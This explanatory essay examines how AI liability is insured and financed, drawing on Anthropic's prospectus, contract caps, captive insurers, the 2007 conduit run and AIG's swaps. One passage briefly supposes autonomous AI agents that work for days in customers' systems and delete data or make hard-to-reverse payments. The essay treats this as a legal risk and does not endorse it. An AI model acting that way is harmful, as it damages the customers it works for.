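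A month earlier, a federal judge had given preliminary approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with a group of authors. Even at the higher figure, OpenAI's cover would have paid only a fifth of that. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic was using some of its own funds for potential settlements. A year later, Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance had not covered the full copyright settlement.

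The authors can still expect their money because Anthropic is rich. Copyright claims are also an unusual kind of AI liability because they concern how a developer obtained and used its training data, and can arise even if no customer ever has an accident. The settlement is good evidence that claims against developers can far exceed their insurance, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after a disaster that injured thousands of people.

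### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, on October 26. In the filing, Anthropic warns that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) describes Anthropic's broader warning that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident.

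Investors can infer only a little from this wording, because lawyers fill prospectuses with warnings, including warnings about remote risks, partly so that shareholders cannot later complain that nobody told them. But Sellers also reports that the prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses with no upper limit. Anthropic has already made these commitments, so they are more informative than a warning about what might happen.

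Anthropic can pay ordinary claims. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand. The copyright settlement comes to little more than 1% of the amount on hand. No AI insurer in the previous section has anything close to $131 billion behind its policies, so on this measure a claimant would much rather depend on Anthropic than on a start-up carrier.

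However, Anthropic has committed to spending nearly seven times its cash on computing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended filing gives these commitments as $895.4 billion. Most of this money is not due yet, and the computing power it buys should earn revenue. If Anthropic failed, though, its suppliers could claim damages for the broken contracts, and they would compete with injured people for its remaining assets.

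Suppose a developer fails with $40 billion of assets. It owes $20 billion to people its model injured and $140 billion to suppliers and lenders, and none of these creditors has priority over the others. Each receives a quarter of what it is owed, so the injured people get $5 billion. If they had been the only creditors, they would have received all $20 billion. A firm that looks extremely rich can therefore be judgment-proof against a large enough harm, and a disaster that produced $20 billion of claims might well drive away its customers and make it fail.

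Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. That duty may influence how carefully the company behaves, but it does not require the company to set aside money for victims.

### Caps and indemnities

Developers can also use contracts to reduce what they owe. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose the small company whose tutoring chatbot injured a student paid the model's developer $40,000 in the past year. The company owes the family $3 million, but the cap lets it recover at most $40,000 from the developer, or 1.3% of the award.

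A liability cap based on the price of a service may have little to do with the harm the service can cause. If competition halves the price of a model, the cap halves too, even though a wrong answer can injure a student as badly as before.

Caps may be weaker than they look. In September 2026, before the public filing, Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reported on the prospectus's discussion of agents. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reported Anthropic's warning that its caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over what autonomous agents do. Its agents can work for days at a time with deep access to a customer's systems, and one could delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. A customer that lost $50 million this way would have a strong incentive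 to pay lawyers to challenge a $40,000 cap.

The prospectus also describes the law on agents as unsettled. For example, courts have not yet decided whether an agent's actions count as a product or a service. This could matter a lot, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, while someone suing over a service usually has to prove carelessness. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has suggested that liability should fall on the developers or users who instruct an agent. He also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible when a tool behaves in an unforeseen way. Claimants would gain if courts put more of the liability on developers, who usually have far more money than the businesses that use their models.

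Contracts move copyright liability the other way, from the customer to the developer. In its commercial terms, Anthropic promises to protect business customers against intellectual property claims over their authorized use of its services and the output, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms of service. The promise, which has some exceptions, also covers the data used to train Anthropic's models. If an author sues a customer because Claude reproduced part of a novel, Anthropic may have to pay for the customer's defence and any damages.

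For the customer, this promise works much like an insurance policy with the premium included in the price. An insurer that sold the same promise would need to hold reserves and capital under a regulator's supervision, but a technology company that makes it as part of a sale generally has none of these duties. Under American accounting rules, the company records a liability for a lawsuit only when a loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount, which may be long after it made the promise.

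Copyright indemnities are also badly exposed to correlated losses. A developer's customers all use the same few models, so one ruling that it trained a model unlawfully could lead to claims against thousands of customers. If defending each of 5,000 customers cost $200,000, the developer would owe $1 billion before paying any damages. An insurer with that much exposure to one court decision would probably try to reinsure some of it.

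Customers also promise to cover some of the developer's liability. Anthropic's terms require them to defend the company and pay judgments against it in third-party claims over the data they put into the model (ConductAtlas reproduces the clause). A large bank can make good on such a promise, but a start-up with $200,000 can cover at most that amount, and the developer bears the rest.

So the contracts tend to leave copyright claims with the developer, who can pay them, and to shift other losses toward customers, many of whom cannot. The developer may only want to limit a risk it cannot control, since it does not see how each customer uses its model. Whatever the motive, an injured student may go uncompensated if the customer cannot pay.

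### Liability and small firms in older industries

If putting liability in thinly capitalized firms protects companies, hazardous industries should have more of these firms. Ringleb and Wiggins tested this prediction in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). During the 1970s, American companies became much more vulnerable to lawsuits over diseases that appear decades after a worker's exposure to a dangerous substance. A large company could protect itself by leaving hazardous work to a small, separate corporation. When the workers fell ill, they could collect only what the small corporation had, if it still existed.

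Ringleb and Wiggins found that between 1967 and 1980, the number of small corporations grew more in industries that exposed workers more heavily to carcinogens. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20%.

That is a very large effect, and the method cannot fully support it, though the direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size. Hazardous industries differ from safe ones in many ways, some of which could also have favoured small firms in the 1970s. The number of corporations also does not measure how much dangerous work they did or how many victims went unpaid.

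Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) has a stronger design. Oil producers in Texas must plug wells they have finished using, but a bankrupt producer leaves the job, and any pollution, to the state. In the early 2000s Texas began requiring producers to post a bond, which is a promise by a bank or bonding company to pay the state if the producer does not. A firm with ten wells or fewer could meet the requirement with a $25,000 bond. Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, and renewal months varied for reasons unrelated to how risky the firm was, so Boomhower could compare producers that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not need one yet.

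About 5% of producers left the industry immediately. Most were small, and they tended to have worse environmental records than those that stayed. Among the remaining firms, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 5% on average. The largest 20%, which produced most of the oil, did not change their output. Environmental outcomes, including groundwater contamination, improved sharply.

This is good evidence that some firms had stayed in business only because they could leave their costs to others. Even such a small guarantee made a difference. A bonding company has to pay if the producer fails, so it has reason to charge risky producers more, demand collateral or turn them away. A producer that has pledged its own cash could lose that money.

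Texas had an easier problem than AI regulators would, because engineers can estimate the cost of plugging a well, while nobody can give a comparable figure for a faulty model. The Texas rule also worked only because the guarantors could pay. A business customer that demands proof of insurance from an AI start-up imposes a similar requirement, but it will screen out very few bad firms if the start-up's insurer cannot pay claims.

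The two studies are more relevant to the thousands of businesses that build products on large developers' models. Neither is about companies like OpenAI, which are large and have reputations to protect. Ringleb and Wiggins thought companies avoided liability by leaving dangerous work to small corporations, and a twelve-month liability cap can achieve some of the same effect by contract. The large company is paid for its part in a risky activity, while a much smaller one faces claims from customers who get hurt.

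### How a captive works

According to the Financial Times, OpenAI considered "self-insurance", which would mean setting aside investors' money to pay claims. It also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that OpenAI would own.

1. The parent company sets up a subsidiary in a state or country that licenses captives, such as Vermont or Bermuda, and gives it capital. Vermont's legal minimum for a captive that insures only its parent is $250,000, though the regulator can demand more.
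2. The parent pays the captive a premium each year. The captive sets aside part of it for claims and invests the money.
3. If a law or a customer requires a policy from a licensed carrier, a fronting carrier issues the policy and the captive reinsures most or all of the risk. The fronting carrier charges a fee. It owes the claim if the captive fails, so it normally demands collateral.
4. The captive may buy reinsurance for losses that are too large for it to pay. Some reinsurers deal only with insurers, so owning one gives the parent access to them.
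5. The captive reports its accounts to its regulator, which usually keeps them confidential. A claimant or a customer generally cannot look up the captive's capital, as they can with an ordinary American carrier.

The fifth step makes it hard to know which developers have captives. The Financial Times described discussions at OpenAI, and since then a developer could have formed a captive for AI liability and told only its regulator and reinsurers. The lack of an announcement is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer has one.

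Captives for data centers should not be counted as evidence that developers are insuring what their models do. Michael Serricchio, who leads the captive business at Marsh in the United States and Canada, expects "explosive growth" in these captives (Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*). The buildings are larger than almost anything insurers have covered, and many stand in areas prone to tornadoes, floods or drought. The forecast needs some caution because Serricchio would not name any companies and Marsh earns money from arranging captives. He also said that some liability would end up in these captives along with construction and property risks, but presumably that means injuries at the site and similar accidents.

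### When a captive adds money for victims

A developer's captive insurer matters to victims only when the developer cannot pay a judgment in full. What they recover then depends on how the developer funded the captive.

Suppose a court orders a developer with $500 million of assets to pay $800 million to people injured by its model. The developer also owes $500 million to lenders, who rank equally with the victims, and it then goes bankrupt. If it has a captive insurer, the captive pays its share first.

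| Arrangement | What happens | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|
| No captive | Victims and lenders share $500 million in proportion to their claims of $800 million and $500 million | About $308 million |
| Captive holding $100 million of the developer's cash | The captive pays $100 million; victims still claim $700 million and share the remaining $400 million with the lenders | About $333 million |
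| The same captive with $300 million of reinsurance, for which the developer paid $10 million | Victims collect $400 million from the captive and its reinsurer, then share $390 million with the lenders | About $573 million |

The captive without reinsurance adds only $25 million for the victims, all of it at the lenders' expense. The developer has no more money than before and has only moved some of it out of the lenders' reach. Even this small benefit may disappear if the captive lends its cash back to its parent, as some captives do, because its main asset is then a debt owed by a bankrupt company.

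Reinsurance adds $240 million more because it brings in money from outside the group. Victims are even better protected if the reinsurer posts collateral, since they then depend less on its solvency. Knowing only that an insurer is a captive is little help in judging it, so a customer or regulator should also ask how much reinsurance it has and from whom.

The best argument for a captive without reinsurance is that it sets money aside early, which the table doesn't show. A developer that is rich today may spend its cash on computing long before a claim arrives. If it puts $100 million into a captive now, and a regulator stops it from taking the money back, the $100 million will still be available to victims in five years. That protection depends heavily on the regulator, and a state or country that competes for captive business may not be strict.

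### Whether an insurance mandate should accept captives

Owners mostly praise captives for saving them money. When a company has no claims, owning a captive lets it keep the premiums and the investment income that would otherwise go to an ordinary insurer. A.M. Best told Naik that the roughly 150 American captives it rates had saved their owners more than $8 billion over five years. Captive Review, a trade publication, counts more than 6,000 captives worldwide with about $240 billion in premiums, nearly a fifth more than two years earlier.

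Those figures show that captives are popular and often good for their owners, but not that they pay victims reliably after a disaster. Captives that seek a rating are also likely to be stronger than those that do not, so the 150 that A.M. Best rates may be a poor guide to the several thousand others.

A better argument for captives is that outside insurers may lack capacity. Oil and gas companies pioneered captives five decades ago for risks that were hard to insure, such as oil spills, and AI developers may now be in a similar position. If Kalinich is right that insurers cannot offer enough cover, developers might be unable to comply with a rule that required them to buy a great deal of outside insurance. A captive could at least start building a fund, and reinsurers might later agree to take part of the risk once they could see its claims records.

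A captive also avoids moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. A developer that pays its own claims still has a reason to prevent them, at least up to the value of its assets. Shavell pointed out that outside insurance weakens that reason if the insurer cannot observe how careful the developer is.

Trout uses the same trade-off to argue for a mandate that bars pure captives. In Trout's model, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard it creates. Insurers can prevent losses by charging riskier customers more, monitoring them, leaving them with part of each loss, or refusing to cover anyone who ignores safety standards. A pure captive creates little moral hazard, but it also adds no independent judgment. If the developer's executives underestimate the danger, they will probably let their own captive charge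 too low a premium.

This is a serious problem in AI if Trout is right about the industry. Trout argues that frontier developers are racing for market share, that overconfidence is common in a young industry full of venture-backed start-ups, and that each company gains only part of the benefit from safety research that its rivals can copy. An outside insurer with its own money at risk would have a reason to disagree with the developer. Trout proposes a specialized insurer that would cover a few major developers and ideally be a mutual, owned by those developers.

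A mutual resembles a captive with several parents, but it can give victims access to much more money. If five developers each put $2 billion into their own captives, the victims of one developer's disaster can draw on $2 billion. If they put the same amounts into a mutual, the victims can draw on $10 billion, and the other four owners have good reason to inspect the fifth. The advantage shrinks if the same kind of failure hits several developers at once. Five companies that use similar training methods and compete for the same customers are a very small and poorly diversified pool.

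Outside insurers don't guarantee better safety either. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to comply superficially and hide information. A weak outside carrier with a careless agency would arguably be worse than a well-funded captive, because it would create moral hazard and still fail to pay claims.

The case against pure captives is therefore strongest when a mandate would accept one in place of outside money. A mandate could instead require a captive to自 pay perhaps the first $500 million of any loss, from cash that the parent cannot borrow back, and require outside reinsurance for the next few billion. The developer would still have a reason to be careful, and the reinsurers would have a reason to check that it was. The hard part would be finding reinsurers willing to sell the cover at a price developers would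 pay.

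## Shadow banking: risk that left bank balance sheets and came back

Before 2007, large banks placed hundreds of billions of dollars of loans and securities in separate companies with almost no capital, and promised to repay the companies' lenders if the companies could not. When the lenders withdrew in August 2007, the banks had to keep their promises and bore nearly all the losses. An insurer that excludes AI from its own policies could similarly end up bearing AI losses if it backs the specialists that sell AI cover.

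These companies were part of the shadow banking system. An ordinary bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends the money out for years, so it could never repay all its depositors at once. Governments therefore insure deposits, and central banks lend to banks in an emergency. *Shadow Banking* (Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, 2010) defines shadow banks as firms that do much the same work "without explicit access to central bank liquidity or public sector credit guarantees". It estimates that American shadow banks had nearly $22 trillion of liabilities in June 2007, compared with around $14 trillion for ordinary banks. The shadow bank figure counts some money more than once because shadow banks often lent to each other.

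Private companies sold guarantees in place of the government's. Pozsar and colleagues argue that these guarantees were too cheap because guarantors, rating agencies, investors and regulators all underestimated how much different assets would fall in value together. Insurers would make the same mistake if they treated 1,000 AI policies as independent when many of the customers use the same model.

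### How a conduit worked

The best-studied kind of shadow bank is the asset-backed commercial paper conduit, a company that sells investors short-term debt, called commercial paper, backed by the company's assets.

1. A bank sets up the conduit and manages it.
2. The conduit buys assets such as mortgages and car loans, typically with three to five years to run.
3. It pays for them by selling commercial paper, most of which falls due within 30 days. The main buyers are money market funds, which look after savers' cash and may buy only highly rated debt.
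4. As each batch of paper falls due, the conduit sells new paper to repay the old.
5. If nobody will buy the new paper, the bank has promised to repay the investors itself.

*Do Global Banks Spread Global Imbalances?* (Acharya and Schnabl, 2010) describes a conduit called Ormond Quay, which the German regional bank Sachsen Landesbank set up in 2004. In July 2007 it held about $11.4 billion of securities, most of them backed by mortgages and all rated AAA by at least one agency. Its own capital was about $36 million, so a fall of just over 0.3% in the value of its assets would have wiped it out. Moody's still gave its short-term debt the highest rating because Sachsen guaranteed it, and accepted the guarantee because Sachsen still had some backing from a state government.

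The investors in this case cared whether the guarantor could pay, because a money market fund loses its own savers' money if a guarantor fails. A judgment-proof firm with a weak liability insurer has less reason to care, since most of the loss falls on someone else. The arrangement was weak because regulators required banks to hold so little capital against their guarantees.

### The capital behind $100 of loans

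Regulators distinguished credit guarantees, which required the bank to repay investors whatever happened to the conduit's assets, from liquidity guarantees, which required it to repay them only if the assets were not in default. They regarded liquidity guarantees as help with a temporary shortage of buyers, so they required banks to hold little or no capital against them.

Banks defined default so that the difference almost never mattered. Assets usually counted as in default only after a rating agency cut them below investment grade or late payments passed a set level. Either would normally take months, but the paper fell due within weeks, so investors who saw trouble coming could decline to reinvest and be repaid with the bank's money.

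The basic capital requirement was 8%. For $100 of loans that carried the full charge, a bank therefore needed these amounts:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Loans on the bank's own balance sheet | 8% × $100 | $8.00 |
| Loans in a conduit with a credit guarantee | 8% × $100 | $8.00 |
| Liquidity guarantee, United States before 2004 | No charge | $0 |
| Liquidity guarantee, United States from July 2004 | 10% × 8% × $100 | $0.80 |
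| Liquidity guarantee, standard approach under the later Basel II rules | 20% × 8% × $100 | $1.60 |

The real saving was slightly smaller, because most conduits also had a credit guarantee on 5–10% of their assets.

In *Securitization without risk transfer*, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) estimate what the discount was worth. They assume that capital costs a bank 5% a year more than safe short-term debt, so the full charge of $8 per $100 of assets costs $0.40 a year. Conduits seem to have earned banks only about $0.10 a year on the same assets, so a bank would have lost $0.30 under the full charge. Under the discounted charge of $0.80, which cost $0.04 a year, it made $0.06. The earnings figure comes from only two banks and ignores running costs, but it would have to be four times as high to change the result. Conduits therefore fail the test of whether a deal would still go through under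 equal capital rules.

The history of the American rule supports this. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, having hidden debts in similar vehicles, accounting standard-setters reviewed conduits. Banks feared that they would soon have to hold full capital against them, and the amount of paper outstanding stopped growing. Growth resumed in late 2004, after regulators settled on the 10% rule. Commercial banks had about $500 billion of paper with liquidity guarantees in September 2004 and $900 billion by July 2007.

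The timing is weak evidence on its own because those years also saw a housing boom. Acharya and colleagues also compared 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees, but not more with credit guarantees, which gave investors almost the same protection without saving capital. If thinly capitalized banks had sponsored conduits only as an investment, they should have sponsored more of both kinds.

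The official capital ratio, which regulators watched most closely, was a poor guide to which banks were doing this, because a conduit let a bank take more risk without lowering the ratio.

Disclosure rules also failed to bring the risk back onto bank balance sheets. New accounting rules required American banks to include their conduits unless an outsider bore most of the expected loss. Highly rated assets rarely default, so their expected loss is tiny. Banks could sell outsiders notes that covered losses of about $0.10 per $100 of assets, keep the risk of a severe loss, and leave the conduit off the balance sheet. Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper and reported less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

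### The run of August 2007

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities because it could no longer value them. Money market funds became reluctant to renew conduits' commercial paper. Within a day, the interest rate conduits paid to borrow overnight rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate. Conduits' outstanding paper fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December.

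This was a run, in which lenders rush to withdraw their money because those who wait may not be repaid. Conduits could not sell three-year assets within a week at a reasonable price, so they needed their sponsors' guarantees.

To find out who lost money, Acharya and colleagues compared conduits by the strength of their guarantees. They used Moody's reports on 938 conduits from 2001 to 2009 and clearing-house records of 777,758 sales of paper. Some sponsors had given weaker guarantees than the two described above. With "extendible" notes, the conduit could delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days, which gave its assets more time to default. Structured investment vehicles (SIVs) also sold longer-term debt that had no guarantee.

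After August 9, paper with these weaker guarantees shrank by roughly half relative to paper with liquidity guarantees. Liquidity and credit guarantees performed about equally well, which is what one would expect if investors considered them the same promise. The defaults by the end of 2008 show the same pattern:

| Guarantee | Paper outstanding, July 2007 | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | $204 billion | 0% |
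| Liquidity | $844 billion | 0% |
| Extendible notes | $243 billion | 7.4% |
| SIV | $104 billion | 16.6% |

If anything, these figures overstate investors' losses. The researchers counted a conduit as defaulting unless they found a statement that it had repaid everyone.

Nobody published the total losses on conduits' assets, so the researchers had to assume a loss rate. At 5%, sponsors lost $68 billion and investors $1.7 billion. At 15%, sponsors lost $204 billion and investors $5.2 billion. The totals are little more than guesses, but the split between sponsors and investors is much firmer, with investors bearing only about 2.5% of the loss in both cases.

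Share prices fit this account. In the three days around August 9, shares of a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than shares of a similar bank with no conduits. There was no such difference in the preceding months.

The harm to a sponsor depended on its size. Citigroup had about $93 billion of conduit paper and $91 billion of regulatory capital, so it could have survived a 5% loss of about $4.6 billion. Sachsen had $12.5 billion of paper and $1.3 billion of capital. A 5% loss would have taken almost half its capital, and a 15% loss would have exceeded it. The German authorities had to rescue Sachsen on August 17.

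Even the full 8% capital charge would not have covered a 15% loss, but it would have made the conduits unprofitable, and Acharya and colleagues think banks would most probably not have set them up. A capital rule can therefore protect people by making a bad deal unprofitable, even if the required capital would be too small to cover the losses in a disaster.

### Spain, Portugal and Canada

Acharya and Schnabl report that in the early 2000s Spain's supervisor imposed the full capital charge, requiring banks to hold 8% against assets in conduits, the same as for assets on their balance sheets. It was reportedly worried about a housing boom. Portugal had a similar rule, perhaps in imitation. Acharya and Schnabl found no conduits sponsored directly by banks in either country. Banco de España's *Financial Stability Report* (2008) likewise states that Spanish banks had no off-balance-sheet positions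 in conduits or SIVs.

One Spanish bank, Santander, was exposed to conduits through Abbey National, its British subsidiary. Acharya and Schnabl could not determine whether Spain had required Santander to hold capital for them. If it had not, a Spanish bank could avoid Spain's rule, the strictest in Europe, by owning a subsidiary in London.

José María Roldán, who ran regulation at the Bank of Spain, later gave the rule much of the credit. He told parliament that the Bank had kept banks from creating such vehicles by making sponsors count them as their own and hold matching capital and provisions (AEB, *Appearance before the Parliamentary Inquiry Committee on the Financial Crisis*, 2017). But in a 2009 interview, *Spanish rules cushioned banks from the crisis, says top regulator*, he had said that Spanish banks were spared "mainly" by their simple retail business. Banks that relied on local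 deposits and mortgages may have had little use for conduits under any rule.

Two countries are too few to settle the question, especially since one may have copied the other. The Spanish result is convincing mostly because it agrees with the American evidence, where growth stalled when banks expected a full charge and resumed when they escaped it.

The rule also did not make Spanish banks safe. Santos (2014) documents how banks and savings banks built up property risk that later caused a severe crisis, and argues that overconfidence in the Bank of Spain's safeguards made people complacent. Supervisors had closed one way of avoiding capital requirements, but banks still took on too much of the same kind of risk where supervisors could see it.

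From 2004, Canada's regulator required banks to hold capital against ordinary liquidity guarantees, but not against guarantees that paid only in a "general market disruption". Most Canadian conduits switched to the second kind. Moody's and S&P refused to rate their commercial paper because they thought the guarantee too weak, but a local agency kept rating it. When buyers disappeared in 2007, some banks paid anyway. Others argued, much like insurers disputing a claim, that the crisis was not a general market disruption. Some conduits defaulted, and investors lost significant amounts.

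Canadian investors therefore depended on the wording of the guarantee as much as on the guarantor's ability to pay. A person injured by an AI system faces the same problem if a solvent insurer can argue that its policy does not apply.

### Mortgage lenders that are not banks

Some risk leaves banks for reasons other than avoiding capital requirements. In the United States, much mortgage lending has moved to companies that take no deposits, and their share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, tried to separate the effect of regulation from that of better technology.

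They studied four changes that burdened banks more in some places than in others. Capital requirements rose, and rules tightened on mortgage servicing rights, which entitle a firm to collect borrowers' payments for a fee. Banks also faced lawsuits over mortgages, and some lenders came under a new supervisor when the government closed their old one. In each case, banks cut lending more where the burden was heavier, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

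In a model of the whole market, regulation accounted for about 60% of shadow banks' growth and technology for about 30%. Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* gives figures of up to 55% and 35%, from a 2017 draft. The estimates differ only slightly, but they depend on the model. The evidence from the local comparisons that regulation mattered is stronger than the model's evidence of how much it mattered.

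Online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than others, and their customers apparently paid for a quicker or more convenient service. This looks more like specialization than regulatory arbitrage, because a lender whose only advantage was cheap capital would have to attract customers with lower prices.

Even the 60% is not all arbitrage, because a bank that stops lending for fear of lawsuits has left the market, and another lender has taken its customers.

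Thinly capitalized lenders often do not keep the main risk either. According to Chicago Booth, online lenders relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee mortgages. If a borrower defaults, the guarantor normally bears most of the loss. *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues 2018) documents limits on how far shadow banks can replace ordinary banks. A lender without deposits can grow quickly only if an institution with a large balance sheet takes its loans.

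Non-bank lenders have kept growing. American Banker's *Largest lenders generate 20% of total mortgage volume* puts independent mortgage companies' share of new loans at 57.8% in 2025. Non-banks serviced 66% of the loans in federally backed securities by value in 2024, up from 27% in 2014, according to *GAO report recommends Ginnie Mae and FHFA strengthen nonbank oversight* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of a report by Congress's audit office.

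The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) warns that these companies have fewer resources than banks and rely on short-term funding that may become unreliable in a downturn. They generally have no federal regulator overseeing their overall safety. The move brought borrowers a better product in some cases, but it also left the country's mortgage system more exposed to a run.

### Whether AI risk returns to the insurers that exclude it

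We can test whether AI risk is following the same path as the conduits by checking whether insurers that exclude AI from their own policies take on that risk anyway by reinsuring or backing specialist agencies. Some insurer must bear each agency's risk, as Chaucer and Axis do for Armilla.

Claimants may be better off if the risk does come back. An insurer could reasonably exclude AI from 50,000 ordinary policies whose holders it cannot inspect, and then back an agency that examines each customer's system. Claimants would still have a strong insurer to collect from. The problem with conduits was that banks kept nearly all the risk but held a tenth of the capital or less. The second part of the test is therefore whether the insurer holds as much capital against the AI risk it takes back as it would if it had sold the policies itself.

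A reinsurer probably gets no equivalent of the banks' 90% capital discount on an ordinary contract, because the American risk-based capital formula generally counts the premiums an insurer receives as a reinsurer along with those it collects directly. An insurer could get a discount by using a subsidiary under lighter rules, as Santander may have done. It could also hold too little capital without any arbitrage, because the formula sorts business into broad lines such as general liability and has no separate charge for the risk that many customers depend on the same AI model.

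Suppose an insurer excludes AI from its own policies but takes 30% of the risk on AI policies sold by each of four agencies. Each agency has sold 200 policies with $5 million limits, so the insurer's share is $300 million per agency and $1.2 billion in total. If 30% of the customers use the same model and a fault in it causes each of them a full-limit loss, the insurer owes $360 million on four contracts that may have looked unrelated. Its managers might well have thought the exclusion had removed the insurer's exposure to AI.

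Outsiders can only partly apply the test because most reinsurance contracts are private. A regulator could ask an insurer how much AI risk it has taken back through each of its agencies and reinsurance contracts, then add up the figures.

Claimants cannot run on a liability insurer the way lenders could run on a conduit. A money market fund could refuse overnight to renew its loan, but an injured person has to prove a claim or negotiate a settlement, often over several years. An insurer with heavy AI losses would therefore have time to raise capital, and would not have to sell all its investments in a falling market.

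The delay can also hide a liability insurer's insolvency for years, whereas the run exposed the conduits' weakness within a day. In the meantime, the insurer can keep selling policies and paying early claimants in full, which leaves less for later ones. Insurers lose this extra time if they have promised to post collateral on demand, as AIG had when it sold credit protection to banks.

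## AIG and the bond insurers: credit protection without enough capital

In the mid-2000s American International Group (AIG) was the largest insurance company in the world by stock market value, and one of its subsidiaries sold protection against losses on American mortgage debt. The subsidiary set aside nothing for claims because the law did not treat its contracts as insurance. In September 2008 AIG ran out of cash, and the US government eventually made $182.3 billion available to rescue it. Specialist bond insurers sold similar protection under insurance law, which required reserves, but some of them collapsed too. Regulating this protection as insurance therefore seems to help only if the rules account for many claims arriving at once.

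### Credit default swaps and mortgage CDOs

A credit default swap works much like insurance on a bond or loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and if the borrower defaults, the seller pays the difference between the bond's face value and what it is then worth. A buyer whose $100 bond falls to $40 receives $60. The buyer's risk therefore depends mostly on whether the seller can pay. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Derivatives and Mortgage-Related Credit Derivatives* (2010), a staff report for the body that Congress set up to investigate the crisis, notes that a bank loses its protection if the borrower and the seller both fail.

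A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a company that buys a pool of debts and pays for them by selling investors claims on the pool, in layers called tranches. Losses hit the bottom tranche first and the top one last. In one early deal, the bank that had made the loans bore the first losses, up to 1.5% of the pool, and outside investors bore the next 5.5%. The top tranche lost money only if losses passed 7% of the pool. Bankers called this tranche super-senior because it ranked above one that already had an AAA rating. AIG insured super-senior tranches.

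Mortgage CDOs were more fragile than this example suggests, because their pools often held tranches of other mortgage securities. Such a tranche might start to lose money when losses on a pool of home loans pass 5%, and be worthless when they reach 8%. Suppose a CDO buys 100 of these tranches, each from a different pool. If losses on the pools are independent, a few tranches fail and the super-senior layer is safe. But if house prices fall across the country and losses on every pool rise from 4% to 8%, all 100 tranches go from intact to worthless, and the super-senior layer is wiped out too.

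In the early 2000s, CDOs often mixed mortgages with other debts, such as aircraft leases and loans on manufactured homes. When some of those other debts did badly in 2002, CDO managers bought more mortgage securities instead, giving up much of their diversification.

### What AIG Financial Products sold

AIG Financial Products, a Connecticut subsidiary with a large London office, began selling credit default swaps in 1998. By the end of 2007 its swaps covered $527 billion of debt, which McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, break down by type:

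| Debt covered | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans | $230 billion | 44% |
| Prime residential mortgages, mostly European | $149 billion | 28% |
| Corporate debt and CDOs made of corporate loans | $70 billion | 13% |
| CDOs holding mortgage securities and other consumer and commercial debt | $78 billion | 15% |

The buyers of the first two kinds were mainly European banks, which used them to lower their capital requirements. Under the international rules in force until the end of 2007, a bank generally needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to companies, but only $1.60 for every $100 that another regulated bank owed it. AIG sold these swaps through a bank it owned, Banque AIG, so a customer could treat its loans as if a bank had guaranteed them and hold $6.40 less capital per $100. If capital costs 5 percentage points a year more than safe debt, as Acharya and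 colleagues assumed for conduits, this saved the customer about $0.32 a year per $100 of loans.

*Regulatory Capital Transactions* (Habayeb 2008), an internal AIG memorandum, explains that AIG negotiated its fees based on how badly the customer needed capital relief, not on how risky the loans were. The German lender Hypo Real Estate, which needed relief badly in December 2007, paid 0.30% a year. The French bank BNP had cut two of its swaps by 20% because it was making fewer loans and needed less relief.

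The customers' behaviour in early 2008 is better evidence of why they bought the swaps than anything they told AIG. New rules were starting to let banks hold less capital against super-senior layers because of their low risk, so the swaps were losing their regulatory value. Fear of defaults had made new swaps more expensive, so the existing ones were becoming more valuable as protection. Customers nevertheless cancelled $54 billion of swaps within about two months, including one on the corporate portfolio with the highest default rate. Habayeb had a motive to play down the credit risk, since AIG was defending its accounting for the swaps, but the cancellations are hard to explain unless customers had bought the swaps for their regulatory value.

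These swaps are a nearly pure example of regulatory arbitrage, and they did AIG almost no harm. In 2008 AIG lost $379 million on the full $379 billion of swaps, or 0.1%. The loans were sound, and other investors would have absorbed substantial losses before AIG did. Regulatory arbitrage can transfer an enormous nominal amount of risk but little real risk, so the size of a market is a poor guide to its potential losses.

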